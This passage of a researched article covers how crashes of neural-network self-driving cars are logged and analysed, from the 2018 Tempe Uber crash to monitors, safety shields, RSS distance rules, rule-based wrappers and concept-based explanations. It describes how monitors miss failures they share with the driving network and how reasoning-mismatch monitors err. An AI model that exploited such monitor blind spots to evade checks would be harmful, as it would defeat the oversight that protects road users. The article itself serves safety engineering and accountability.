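# Recording, Replaying and Judging Incidents in Self-Driving Cars Controlled by Neural Networks

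## What has to be explained after a crash, and to whom

A self-driving car is a vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The software uses data from cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to plan a path for the next few seconds. Much of this work is now done by neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The driving network is the network, or set of networks, that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands.

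After an ordinary crash, the police can question the driver. Investigators can't get a reliable explanation from a driving network, so people have to reconstruct what it did from records and tests, and then judge it. How hard this is depends a good deal on the software's design.

### From sensors to steering

The older design is modular, and Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe it in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* as a pipeline. A localisation module matches sensor data against a stored map to find the car's position. Perception finds the objects around the car, labels them and estimates their speed. Prediction forecasts where each will go over several seconds, planning picks a path among them, and control converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Any of these modules may contain a neural network, but they pass each other information that an engineer can read,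 such as an object, a label like "pedestrian", a speed or a forecast path. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the design's main advantage is that engineers can pinpoint the module that malfunctioned. Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that Tesla used to work on modular software because it was easier to debug, but moved away from it because human values were so hard to write down as code.

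An end-to-end system uses one network, trained as a whole, for most of the path from sensors to driving. During training, an error in the final driving output leads to corrections in every layer. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla switched to such a system in 2024, when a single network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code. The label is loose, because many current end-to-end systems still produce intermediate results, such as a map of occupied space or a set of detected objects. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network in these systems learns the intermediate results to serve the final plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that the robotaxi company trains end to end but that also outputs objects and road elements. A separate layer in the car can use these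 outputs to check each proposed path.

Waymo argues in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision. Waymo competes with firms that sell such systems, but the research paper *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) also singles out lack of interpretability as a significant problem of the design.

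The difficulty is that a network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. In the training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the network first learns to predict what human drivers did with the wheel and pedals. A training program repeatedly measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In a second phase, the program rewards outcomes such as wider safety margins and smoother driving. Nobody enters a rule like "slow down for a person pushing a bicycle". If the car does slow down, that tendency is spread across many weights, each of which also affects other behaviour. An engineer could print out every weight and every value the network computed in the second before a crash and still not know why the car acted as it did.

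### Seeing a decision and answering for it

Transparency means being able to see how a decision was made. Accountability means being able to test the decision against a standard and hold someone answerable for it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) defines accountability more narrowly, as compliance with the legal principles of a given jurisdiction, and leaves out the need for someone to be answerable. Transparency and accountability can each exist without the other. The paper notes that Mercedes-Benz announced it would take legal responsibility for accidents involving its self-driving systems, which establishes who is answerable but doesn't explain any decision the systems make. Investigators may also understand a crash in detail and still find that nobody is clearly answerable for it.

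A person or a company has to answer for the crash. A network has no assets to pay damages, a penalty gives it no motive to improve, and it changes only when someone retrains or replaces it. People also chose its training data, the limits on its braking, and the roads where it would drive.

After a crash, the explanation needed depends on who is asking. Engineers ask which part to change. Insurers ask who pays and how much, and may settle without learning why the software acted as it did. Regulators ask whether the other cars running the same software should stay on the road, and often cannot wait long for an answer. Courts ask whether someone broke a duty and whether the breach caused the harm.

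Safety investigators ask what caused the crash and how to prevent the next one. In the United States, this is the job of the federal National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB states in the opening pages of *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that it does not assign fault or blame, and that federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages arising from the accident. A court therefore has to get the same facts from other sources.

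### The crash in Tempe

That NTSB report concerns a crash in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018. A Volvo XC90 running test software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat in the driver's seat, ready in principle to take over. The software was modular, and it kept a trace, meaning a time-ordered record of inputs, internal values and outputs. From it the NTSB assembled this sequence:

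| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label given to the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and next lane |
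| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

The damage came from what the software did each time the woman's label changed. It predicted an object's path from a goal typical of that kind of object, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from the object's tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. When the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated her as a new object. An object labelled "other" had no goal either, so the software assumed it was stationary. For more than four seconds, the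 sensors detected her walking steadily across the road, while the software kept treating her as either stationary or travelling along a lane beside the car. If the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted the crossing from her speed, although Uber had not given pedestrians away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (0.71 g) or a very abrupt change in braking. The software then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her. After the delay, the software was designed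 to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would avoid the collision entirely. Braking that hard would not have avoided it, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

The car had begun to slow a little earlier because its route included a right turn at the next junction. Someone with only the speed data from an event data recorder (EDR), the crash recorder in ordinary cars, could easily have mistaken this slowing for a reaction to the woman.

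Investigators could follow all this because people had written the decisive rules. An engineer can find the instruction "drop the history when the label changes", read it and be asked to defend it. An end-to-end network might behave as if it contained the same rule, but no line of code would state it. Even in Tempe the trace was incomplete, because the table does not show why the label switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "other".

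### From a log to a judgement

There are seven steps between a drive and a verdict. A person or device observes the software while it runs, and a recorder keeps the trace. Engineers re-run the software on the trace, vary the scene, and query the software to find out what it would have done if the facts had been different. Lawyers compare the driving with the law, and a person or body with authority decides. The Tempe investigation included all seven steps, some in rudimentary form.

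The recordings contradicted the operator's account, which was wrong because she either misremembered or was not candid. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet she used to communicate with the driving software. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the centre console 23 times in the last three minutes or so, and records from a streaming service showed a television programme playing on her account for the entire trip. Recordings can also mislead. In the forward-facing video, the woman who was struck becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, yet when the police re-enacted the scene at night, the officer at the wheel could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

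For the re-run, Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, six months newer than the original. The company reported that this version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time to prevent the crash. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, adds that the new version contained other changes besides the repairs to tracking and braking. The test, which relies on Uber's own account, therefore indicates that the later software would have avoided the crash, but not which change made the difference.

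Uber had switched off Volvo's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking during automated driving because its radars and Volvo's used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with that braking active, in 20 versions that varied the speed and angle of the woman's walk. The car missed her in 17 and struck her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a straight, steady walk, and it had a commercial interest in the result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, staged the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a standard XC90, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed markedly before hitting it.

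These tests all support counterfactuals, statements about what would or might have happened had some stated fact been different. The most important kind in law concerns but-for causes. A fact is a but-for cause of the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. The one-second braking delay shows why applying this idea takes care. On the NTSB's figures, the car was travelling at about 19 metres per second when the delay began, with roughly 22 metres to go. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant deceleration *a* takes a distance of *v*²/2*a*, which is about 27 metres at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Removing the delay alone would therefore not have stopped the car in time, though it would have made the impact less severe. If Uber had also raised the limit to the 0.92 g that the police found the car could manage on that road, the stopping distance would have been about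 21 metres. In theory, the car would then have just stopped in time, assuming the brakes took effect instantly. Whether the delay "caused" the collision thus depends on what else one holds fixed, and anyone who asserts a but-for cause ought to say what they are holding fixed.

A crash can also have several but-for causes, and the but-for test does not rank them. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The outcome would probably also have been different if the woman had used the crosswalk or if Volvo's braking had been on.

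The law does not do so mechanically either. Arizona required anyone crossing outside a crosswalk to yield to vehicles, and required drivers to "exercise due care" to avoid hitting any pedestrian. Sensors cannot measure due care, because the phrase has what legal philosophers call open texture, a vagueness that only judgement can resolve. The state also forbade people to watch television images while driving. Applying that rule takes more than checking the streaming records, because someone must also decide whether a person supervising a self-driving car is driving.

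Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB adopted its report twenty months later. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing causes, and the woman's crossing and the state's lax supervision of testing as further factors. All six of its recommendations went to organisations, including Uber and the state of Arizona.

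Much of the evidence for that ranking came from outside the car's log. The software had reported no fault during the trip. It discarded the tracking history and withheld braking because Uber had designed it to, and the log could not show whether that design was acceptable for a public road, so investigators turned to interviews and company records. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and they practiced such encounters in the company's training course. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the footage, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's footage before the night of the crash.

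## Monitors and rule layers around a driving network

In Tempe, the operator was responsible for monitoring the software, and she had little supervision herself. Engineers can give part of that job to a program. A wrapper is software placed around a driving network that reads its inputs and outputs, and sometimes its internal activity, without retraining it. A monitor is a wrapper that checks each input or output against stated conditions and records or reports breaches. Because people write these conditions down, an investigator can read them after a crash and ask who chose them, even if the network itself is opaque.

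A monitor's log can show that the network proposed a dangerous path, when it did so and which condition the path broke, but not why the network proposed it. Explaining that takes other tools, such as the concept-based explanations in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), which attach names like "close" to a network's internal activity.

### A checker that can overrule the network

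Control engineers have long used a pattern called Simplex for software they can't fully verify. It combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can prove safe, and a switch between them. In a self-driving car, the driving network is the complex controller, and the simple one may do little more than brake while keeping the car in its lane. In each cycle, the switch uses the car's current state and the network's command to calculate whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe afterwards. If so, the command goes to the brakes and steering; otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The safety argument then depends on the switch and the simple controller, both small pieces of code, rather than on the network.

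*Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) describes a related design, the "dependability cage". Two monitors watch the car's subsystems, and a reaction component brings the car to a safe state if either detects a fault. The monitors also check whether the car is in a kind of situation that its developers knew of or tested. A log entry showing that the car had entered an untested situation could matter in court, because it bears on whether the company should have let the car drive there.

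A shield does most of its calculation in advance. Engineers build a simplified model of the car and the other road users, and an algorithm treats driving as a game in which the others may make any move the model allows. For every state, the algorithm works out which actions leave the car able to avoid a collision whatever allowed moves the others make. On the road, the shield looks up the current state and lets the network's action through if it is one of these. Otherwise, the shield substitutes one that is. A probabilistic shield uses estimated risks instead of worst cases.

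Sensor data is always slightly old, so the true state may differ from the one the shield looks up. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extended shields to handle such delays and tested shields in driving simulators. The guarantee still covers only situations that the shield's model allows. If engineers assumed that pedestrians never run faster than 3 metres per second, the guarantee doesn't cover a teenager who sprints faster than that.

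A recorder attached to a Simplex switch or a shield can save the state used in the check, the action the network proposed, the result of the check and the action the car took.

### A safe distance that anyone can recalculate

All these checkers need a definition of danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They worked at Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology, so they had a stake in how regulators define safe driving. They started from the duty of care in negligence law, which requires "reasonable care" without specifying a distance in metres. RSS replaces "reasonable" with explicit assumptions about the worst that other road users will do.

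The simplest case is one car following another. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes some time to respond, and at worst it is speeding up during that time. Then it brakes, at no less than a stated minimum rate. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops short of the front one. The minimum gap *d* is therefore:

*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*₂² / 2*B*

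Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's maximum acceleration during that time. *b* is the rear car's minimum braking, and *B* is the front car's maximum braking. If the sum is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

For example, two cars might be travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, a maximum acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and minimum and maximum braking of 4 and 8 metres per second squared. In the half second before it brakes, the rear car covers 7.5 metres at its original speed plus 0.25 metres from accelerating, and reaches 16 metres per second. It then needs 32 metres to stop at minimum braking, while the front car stops in about 14.06 metres at maximum braking. The minimum gap is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.06, or about 25.7 metres, which the rear car would cover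 in 1.7 seconds at its original speed.

When the gap falls below this minimum, the situation counts as dangerous under RSS, and the rear car must make a "proper response". Once the response time is over, it must brake at the minimum rate or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car which always responds this way never hits the car in front, provided that the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) turns the rules into formal models and proves safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. In traffic, the software calculates a limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest.

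RSS was designed with blame in mind. It defines when a situation became dangerous and assigns responsibility to whichever car then failed to respond properly. A monitor running RSS can log the gap between the cars, the minimum safe gap, the moment the situation became dangerous and the braking that followed, so an investigator can redo the calculation on paper.

The required gap depends heavily on the parameters, though. If minimum braking is 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap in the example shrinks to 15 metres. If the response time is one second, it grows to 38. Whether a car following at 20 metres has broken the rule therefore depends on the chosen values. If the model assumes that front cars can stop instantly, the example requires almost 40 metres and traffic hardly flows, but if it assumes gentle braking, the proof fails whenever a real driver brakes harder. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues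 want regulators to set the values, which seems right, because a company that sets its own is writing the standard by which others will judge it. Even then, RSS remains one interpretation of the duty of care, and a court could reach another.

### From a stated value to a test

Following distance is easy to put into numbers, but many things people want from a car are not. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for turning an abstract value into a test a machine can run. The network stays a black box, and the "glass box" is the set of visible limits around its inputs and outputs.

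In the interpretation stage, people translate a value into norms, and the norms into requirements. They write each translation in the form "X counts as Y in context C". The paper's example is a bank's mortgage software. Under one norm, asking customers only for what the tax agency already knows counts as respecting their privacy. The resulting requirement is that no other personal data enters the system.

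A driving version might begin with care for pedestrians. On a residential street, that could mean passing them slowly and leaving them room. The requirement might be that planned speed stays below 20 km/h whenever the planned path runs within 2 metres of a detected pedestrian.

In the observation stage, a monitor checks inputs and outputs against the requirements. It needs no access to the network's internals, so the same checks can be used on very different systems. The monitor records which requirements were met and which were broken, and each requirement can be traced to a norm and a value. After a crash, this helps separate the complaint that the car broke a requirement from the complaint that it met a requirement that interpreted the value poorly. The two are easy to confuse, but the second is about the people who wrote the requirement.

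It is hard to set the right limits on a network's output. In the mortgage example, a cap on interest at 1.5 times the central bank's rate works until that rate approaches zero, when almost no loan could comply. A cap of two points above the central bank's rate avoids this but may be too loose to guarantee fairness. The 20 km/h rule is likewise too strict when a pedestrian is behind a guard rail and probably too lax when a toddler is at the kerb.

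Some requirements can also only be checked across many events, such as whether similar customers are treated equally, or whether a car gives way as readily at night as by day. Aler Tubella and her co-authors did not build a working glass box, so they offer a disciplined way to write conditions but no measured results. Traffic law is an obvious source of norms for cars. Engineers have since written parts of it as logical formulas, which a compliance monitor from 2026 checks on board.

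### Subsystems that check one another

A glass box treats the whole driving system as one unit, whereas *Accountability Layers*, by the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin, models the way its parts fit together on human organisations. Each subsystem runs a sanity check on its own output. Neighbouring subsystems form overlapping "committees" that continually exchange reports, and a synthesiser reconciles conflicting reports. After a failure, the synthesiser combines the members' observations into one account.

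Such a check might have caught the changing labels in Tempe. It could flag them without any knowledge of the network, because solid objects don't turn into other kinds of object as they cross a road. A synthesiser could have logged the conflict between the labels and the woman's steady track as it arose, but it might not have resolved the conflict correctly or in time.

An earlier talk by Gilpin, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, describes step by step how a program assembles an account from a log of the CAN bus, the internal network over which the car's electronic units exchange messages. Each log entry has a time, a code and some values, such as the rotation speed of the front wheels. The program first looks for edges, the moments when something changes, such as when the driver presses the brake. It turns these into intervals and checks them against constraints, for example that nobody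 should accelerate during a sharp turn. Throughout, it records which facts each conclusion depends on, so the finished account includes its evidence.

Gilpin's group used this method to explain simulated skids. The logs came from a simulated Toyota Prius with only ten message codes, because manufacturers don't publish the codes and real crash data was unavailable. Work on monitoring perception had only just begun. Missing data can lead even a good method to the wrong explanation. In the same talk, given soon after the Tempe crash, Gilpin said that the collision looked unavoidable on the few facts then public, but the trace that the NTSB later published showed how early the sensors had detected the woman.

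A plausibility check also needs common sense, which is tedious to write out as rules. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a language model instead. Given a list of what the car has observed, the model judges whether each object is common to meet while driving and whether it could lead the car to do something unsafe. In one example, it flags a green balloon because the car might mistake it for a green traffic light, a case few engineers would have thought to write a rule for. But because the checker is itself a neural network, an investigator can't read its conditions as they could read a rule.

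### Rule-based agents over learned drivers

Some wrappers take over much of the driving. In *ML-MAS*, Al Shukairi and Cardoso (2023) put a rule-based agent on top of a trained network and tested the pair in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent has beliefs about its surroundings and a set of plans, each with conditions for its use.

Its inputs are lidar, the car's speed and the state of the traffic lights, which the simulator supplies directly. A filter reduces more than 50,000 lidar points to 12, the two nearest in each of six directions. The network then proposes a steering, throttle and brake command, which the agent receives along with the filtered data. The network's command goes through unless one of the agent's seven plans applies, in which case the agent's command takes priority. One plan brakes fully when the car is moving and an obstacle is less than 4.5 metres ahead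 and less than 2 metres to the side. Others get the car moving at a green light or get it out of a traffic jam.

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with each infraction. When paired with a network called LAV, the agent raised the score by 18.1% while issuing only 8.1% of the commands, and collisions fell from 0.394 to 0.12 per kilometre. With a second network, TransFuser, the score rose only from 44.8% to 48.4%. The cars completed more of their routes but committed more infractions.

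Al Shukairi and Cardoso had written most of the plans after watching LAV fail, which probably explains the difference. A rule layer fitted to one network's weaknesses may work poorly with another, including an updated version of the same network. An investigator should therefore ask which version of the network the rules were written for.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a more elaborate wrapper. The driving network proposes paths as usual. A separate detector, with its own camera, lidars and radars, builds a list of surrounding objects, and a rule-based verifier scores each path against that list. If no path passes, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) chooses from 15 manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. Ordinary code turns the choice into exact paths, and the verifier checks those too. If the verifier rejects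 them all, it sends its reasons to the model, which tries again. If the attempts run out, the car brakes.

The verifier scores each path with a fixed formula. The score is zero if the verifier predicts a collision or the path ends off the road. Otherwise, the main part of the score is (5*T* + 5*P* + 2*L*)/12, where *T* stands for time to collision, *P* for progress and *L* for lane keeping, each between 0 and 1. A path needs a score of 0.43 to pass.

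A path that fails the time-to-collision test against another vehicle, but makes full progress and keeps its lane, scores 7/12, or about 0.58, and passes. A failure involving a pedestrian rules the path out. To detect departures from the road or lane, the verifier in the main configuration checks only the end of the path. A log entry showing that the verifier "admitted" a path is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a reader might assume.

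The main tests used Fail2Drive, a set of 200 simulated routes, half of them with unusual hazards. Adding the parts one at a time to a network called SparseDriveV2 gave these results:

| Configuration | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a corrected object list as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
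| Full system, given the simulator's true object positions | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Slow responses are an obstacle to using the full system on a road. The median request to the vision-language model took 4.7 seconds with Anthropic's Opus 5 and 4.4 seconds with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the simulator was paused during each request. A real car at 15 metres per second would travel about 70 metres while waiting for Opus 5. The results therefore don't demonstrate protection in real time, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The verifier alone is much faster, taking a median of 12 milliseconds to check a single path.

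The wrapper's memory may be more useful to investigators than its driving, because the memory keeps the rejected paths, the reasons for rejection, and the manoeuvres and settings the software tried next. ML-MAS keeps much less, mainly a count of how many frames each plan controlled.

### When the monitor shares the network's blind spots

Most of these checks rely on a list of nearby objects, and if the driving network supplies that list, the network's mistakes carry over to the monitor. An RSS monitor calculates no minimum distance to a car that perception has missed, so it logs no breach even when the two cars crash. For accountability, this is worse than having no monitor, because a log with no breaches looks like evidence that the car drove properly.

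In a small demonstration, *AutoAgent0* tested a rival monitor, one of several in its tests, that was designed to trigger braking when the driving network's own scores for its candidate paths suggested uncertainty. With a pedestrian in the lane, the warning never lasted the three consecutive updates needed to trigger the brakes, and the car hit the pedestrian. The full AutoAgent0 wrapper, which has a separate detector, rejected the path and held the car still.

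The standard reply is to use independent sensing. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues ask that at least two independent subsystems be able to detect any given object. If each subsystem makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 30,000, and the errors are unrelated, both will do so in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But heavy rain can degrade a camera and a lidar together, and two networks trained on similar data may fail on the same odd object. Investigators should ask how the company tested for independence, since having multiple sensors doesn't establish it.

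Independent sensing also introduces errors. In the last two rows of the table, which differ mainly in perception, giving the wrapper the true positions of objects raised success by about seven points.

Engineers can also check the perception system for internal contradictions. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) uses a diagnostic graph, which links each possible fault to the consistency tests it would cause to fail. The monitor uses the pattern of failed tests to infer which component is at fault. In simulated tests on Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, it ran in milliseconds and detected some failures early enough to prevent an accident. The diagnosis would be as useful to an investigator as the warning, because it identifies a specific component. But consistency tests can't detect an error that all the components share.

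### What false alarms cost

Uber delayed emergency braking by a second because it feared false alarms, and a stricter monitor raises the same concern. *AutoAgent0* measured the trade-off on 34 routes by varying the verifier's pass threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 cut collisions from 0.059 per route to none, but the car ran out of time on 12 routes instead of two. A company that sets this threshold is deciding how much delay to accept to reduce the risk of collisions, and a court may later want to know who made that decision and on what data.

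An RSS braking layer showed the same tension in a comparison on 160 routes. It raised the driving score from 66.7 to 69.5, but the share of successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RSS, because the software carried out a braking request only if the verifier also scored the braking path higher than the network's path.

Monitors that check explanations also raise false alarms. Some recent driving networks write out their reasoning along with the path, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tested monitors that flag mismatches between the two. The best reached an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 means catching every mismatch with no false alarms. Many false alarms came from misclassifying a car following a bend as changing lanes. With Anthropic's Opus 5.5 as the judge, the score rose from 0.61 with raw path coordinates to 0.82 when the monitor also provided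 the car's position relative to the lane.

False alarms also make a monitor's records less useful as evidence in court. If a monitor raises fifty alarms a day and nearly all are wrong, the alarm just before a crash proves little about the danger. But the records may show that the company knew its monitor was unreliable or got used to ignoring it.

### When the override is part of the cause

Once a wrapper can brake or steer, it can also cause a crash. If it brakes hard for an object that isn't there and the car behind runs into it, the network may have done nothing wrong. Simulator results show this risk. With LAV, the ML-MAS agent slightly increased off-road infractions per kilometre, because its plans include reversing and turning away from obstacles. Al Shukairi and Cardoso explain that the agent may commit a minor infraction to avoid a larger one. In *AutoAgent0*, adding recovery manoeuvres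 led to nearly three times as many collisions as braking alone, though far more routes were successful.

The wrapper is still worth including, given how many collisions both systems prevented, but it needs its own record. At a minimum, the log should hold both the action the network proposed and the action the car carried out. If the network proposed a safe path and the car left it, the investigator examines the wrapper. If both actions were dangerous, the network failed and the monitor did not catch the failure. This record matters more when different companies supply the network and the wrapper, because each has a reason to blame the other.

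Even logging both the proposed and executed actions may not be enough. In one *AutoAgent0* test with animals crossing the road, the RSS layer requested braking, but the network's path scored higher and was chosen instead, and the car collided. A log of the two actions would not show the braking request. The recorder also has to save overruled requests, along with the rules and parameter values in force at the time. When the car doesn't follow the network's proposal, the recording can't show what would have happened if it had.

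ML-MAS shows how easily such a log can have a gap. The network's proposed command reaches the agent in a readable form, so saving it would be simple. But when the agent brakes hard for a crossing obstacle, it repeats the braking command for a number of frames equal to three times the speed reading. At a reading of 10, that is 30 frames, or a second and a half. The software doesn't request a command from the network during those frames, so there is no proposal to record for the most important moments of the incident. To close the gap, engineers would have to keep the network running during the override and save commands that the car never used.

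## Explanations of what the network saw and why it acted

Even a complete log of proposed and executed commands doesn't show why the network proposed what it did. Engineers have tried to explain these decisions with modules that output a named concept, a highlighted part of an image or a written sentence. An investigator needs a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what actually produced the decision, but an unfaithful explanation can look just as plausible. Suppose a car stops at a crosswalk while someone is crossing, and its screen shows "stopping for pedestrian". If the network actually reacted to the painted stripes, the message fits the scene but gives the wrong reason, and the car may hit someone who crosses where there are no stripes.

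### Making a planner decide through named concepts

MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, to guarantee faithful explanations through the planner's design. The version of *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* published in *Nature* in September 2026 gives the fullest account.

The planner in that work receives a description of the scene from the perception software rather than raw images. It generates 146 candidate paths and, for each one, computes an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the path and the scene. A final layer turns each embedding into a score, and the car follows the highest-scoring path. The planner learned from 80 hours of expert driving, so a high score means the path resembles what a human would have driven.

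To attach CW-Net, engineers replace the planner's final layer with two small networks. The first, a concept classifier, converts each embedding into values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, a scoring network, computes the path's score from those values alone, so they always affect which path is chosen, even when they are wrong about the road. The rest of the planner stays frozen during training. Training gives equal weight to matching the concept values to each scene's labels and to giving the highest score to the path that the original planner chose.

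This guarantee covers only the altered planner. Unlike an ordinary wrapper, CW-Net replaces a layer of the planner and trains the replacement, so it can't show why an unmodified planner crashed. At best it describes a close copy, whose driving in simulation differed from the original's by less than 1% on every measure.

MIT's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* puts the training data at 130 million examples of scenes, each labelled with several concepts. These concepts are kinds of situation, such as "close", which means that the car is within 3 metres of another vehicle. The *Nature* paper describes one dataset of 500,000 scenes with eight concepts and another of three million scenes with ten, so the 130 million examples can't be separate scenes. Pairing each scene with its 146 candidate paths gives 73 million and 438 million training examples, and neither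 total matches MIT's figure.

The classifier learned many of these concepts poorly. On scenes held back from training, its precision, the share of positive readings that were correct, averaged 23%, and it found 77% of the real cases. Its F1 score was 0.82 for driving slowly but close to zero for cyclists. Yet the classifier's values were enough to reproduce the original planner's driving almost exactly. This suggests that they carry information the concept names don't describe, since training also adjusted them to reproduce the planner's choices. An investigator can rely on the values having determined the score, but should treat the names as approximate.

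### Three puzzling stops on a test track

The team ran CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and a dashboard that showed the concepts as percentages. They recorded what the driver thought was happening, both before and after the driver considered the display.

The car repeatedly stopped just short of a passenger pickup zone, and the driver assumed the zone was the reason. But the display showed a high value for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car farther from some parked vehicles and engaged self-driving again, the value dropped and the car drove on.

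At another spot, the car always stopped beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value of the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, with a similar pattern of concept values. The planner apparently stopped the car because it wrongly detected a stopped vehicle.

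In both cases, much of the evidence came from an experiment. The version of CW-Net on the track had no concept for pickup zones or cones, so the display could not have confirmed the driver's guess even if the guess had been correct. For the parked vehicles, the team also used a simpler design in which the concept classifier runs alongside the original scoring layer and doesn't affect the driving. If the classifier's values are wrong, the planner may have made the same mistake or the classifier may have misread the planner, and the display can't show which.

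The team also drove towards a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, but "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver gradually became more cautious and engaged self-driving at lower speeds. Later analysis found that perception had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to use information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a backup system had braked.

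In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Motional's own account, Tomov (2026) writes of CW-Net, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". The cyclist test is a counterexample. Concept values explain which path the planner preferred, but a monitor that overrules the planner can brake for reasons those values don't show. Someone with only video of the stops would have concluded that the planner handled cyclists well, while someone with only the concept values might have suspected a fault but could not have identified what stopped the car.

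### What the display did for people

To see whether other people would benefit, the team showed replays of the three track incidents to nine Motional drivers and test staff and 30 members of the public. Participants rated two possible reasons for what the car did, predicted what it would do if something changed, and said how confident they were. They then watched the replays with the concept display and answered the same questions. The team counted understanding as improved if a participant switched to the correct reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one. Eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 others improved, and those who did also tended to make better predictions. But no comparison group watched the replays a second time without the display, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the incidents twice or from guessing the expected answer from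 the display.

A later online study had a control group and used 12 video clips from public roads in Las Vegas, six of them showing surprising behaviour. Of the 99 people who passed the attention checks, 51 saw the concept display and 48, the control group, saw the car's speed and steering. After each clip, the screen went blank and participants answered six questions about what information the car was using, why it behaved as it did and what it would do if something changed.

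| Type of question | Effect in surprising clips (*d*) | Effect in ordinary clips (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
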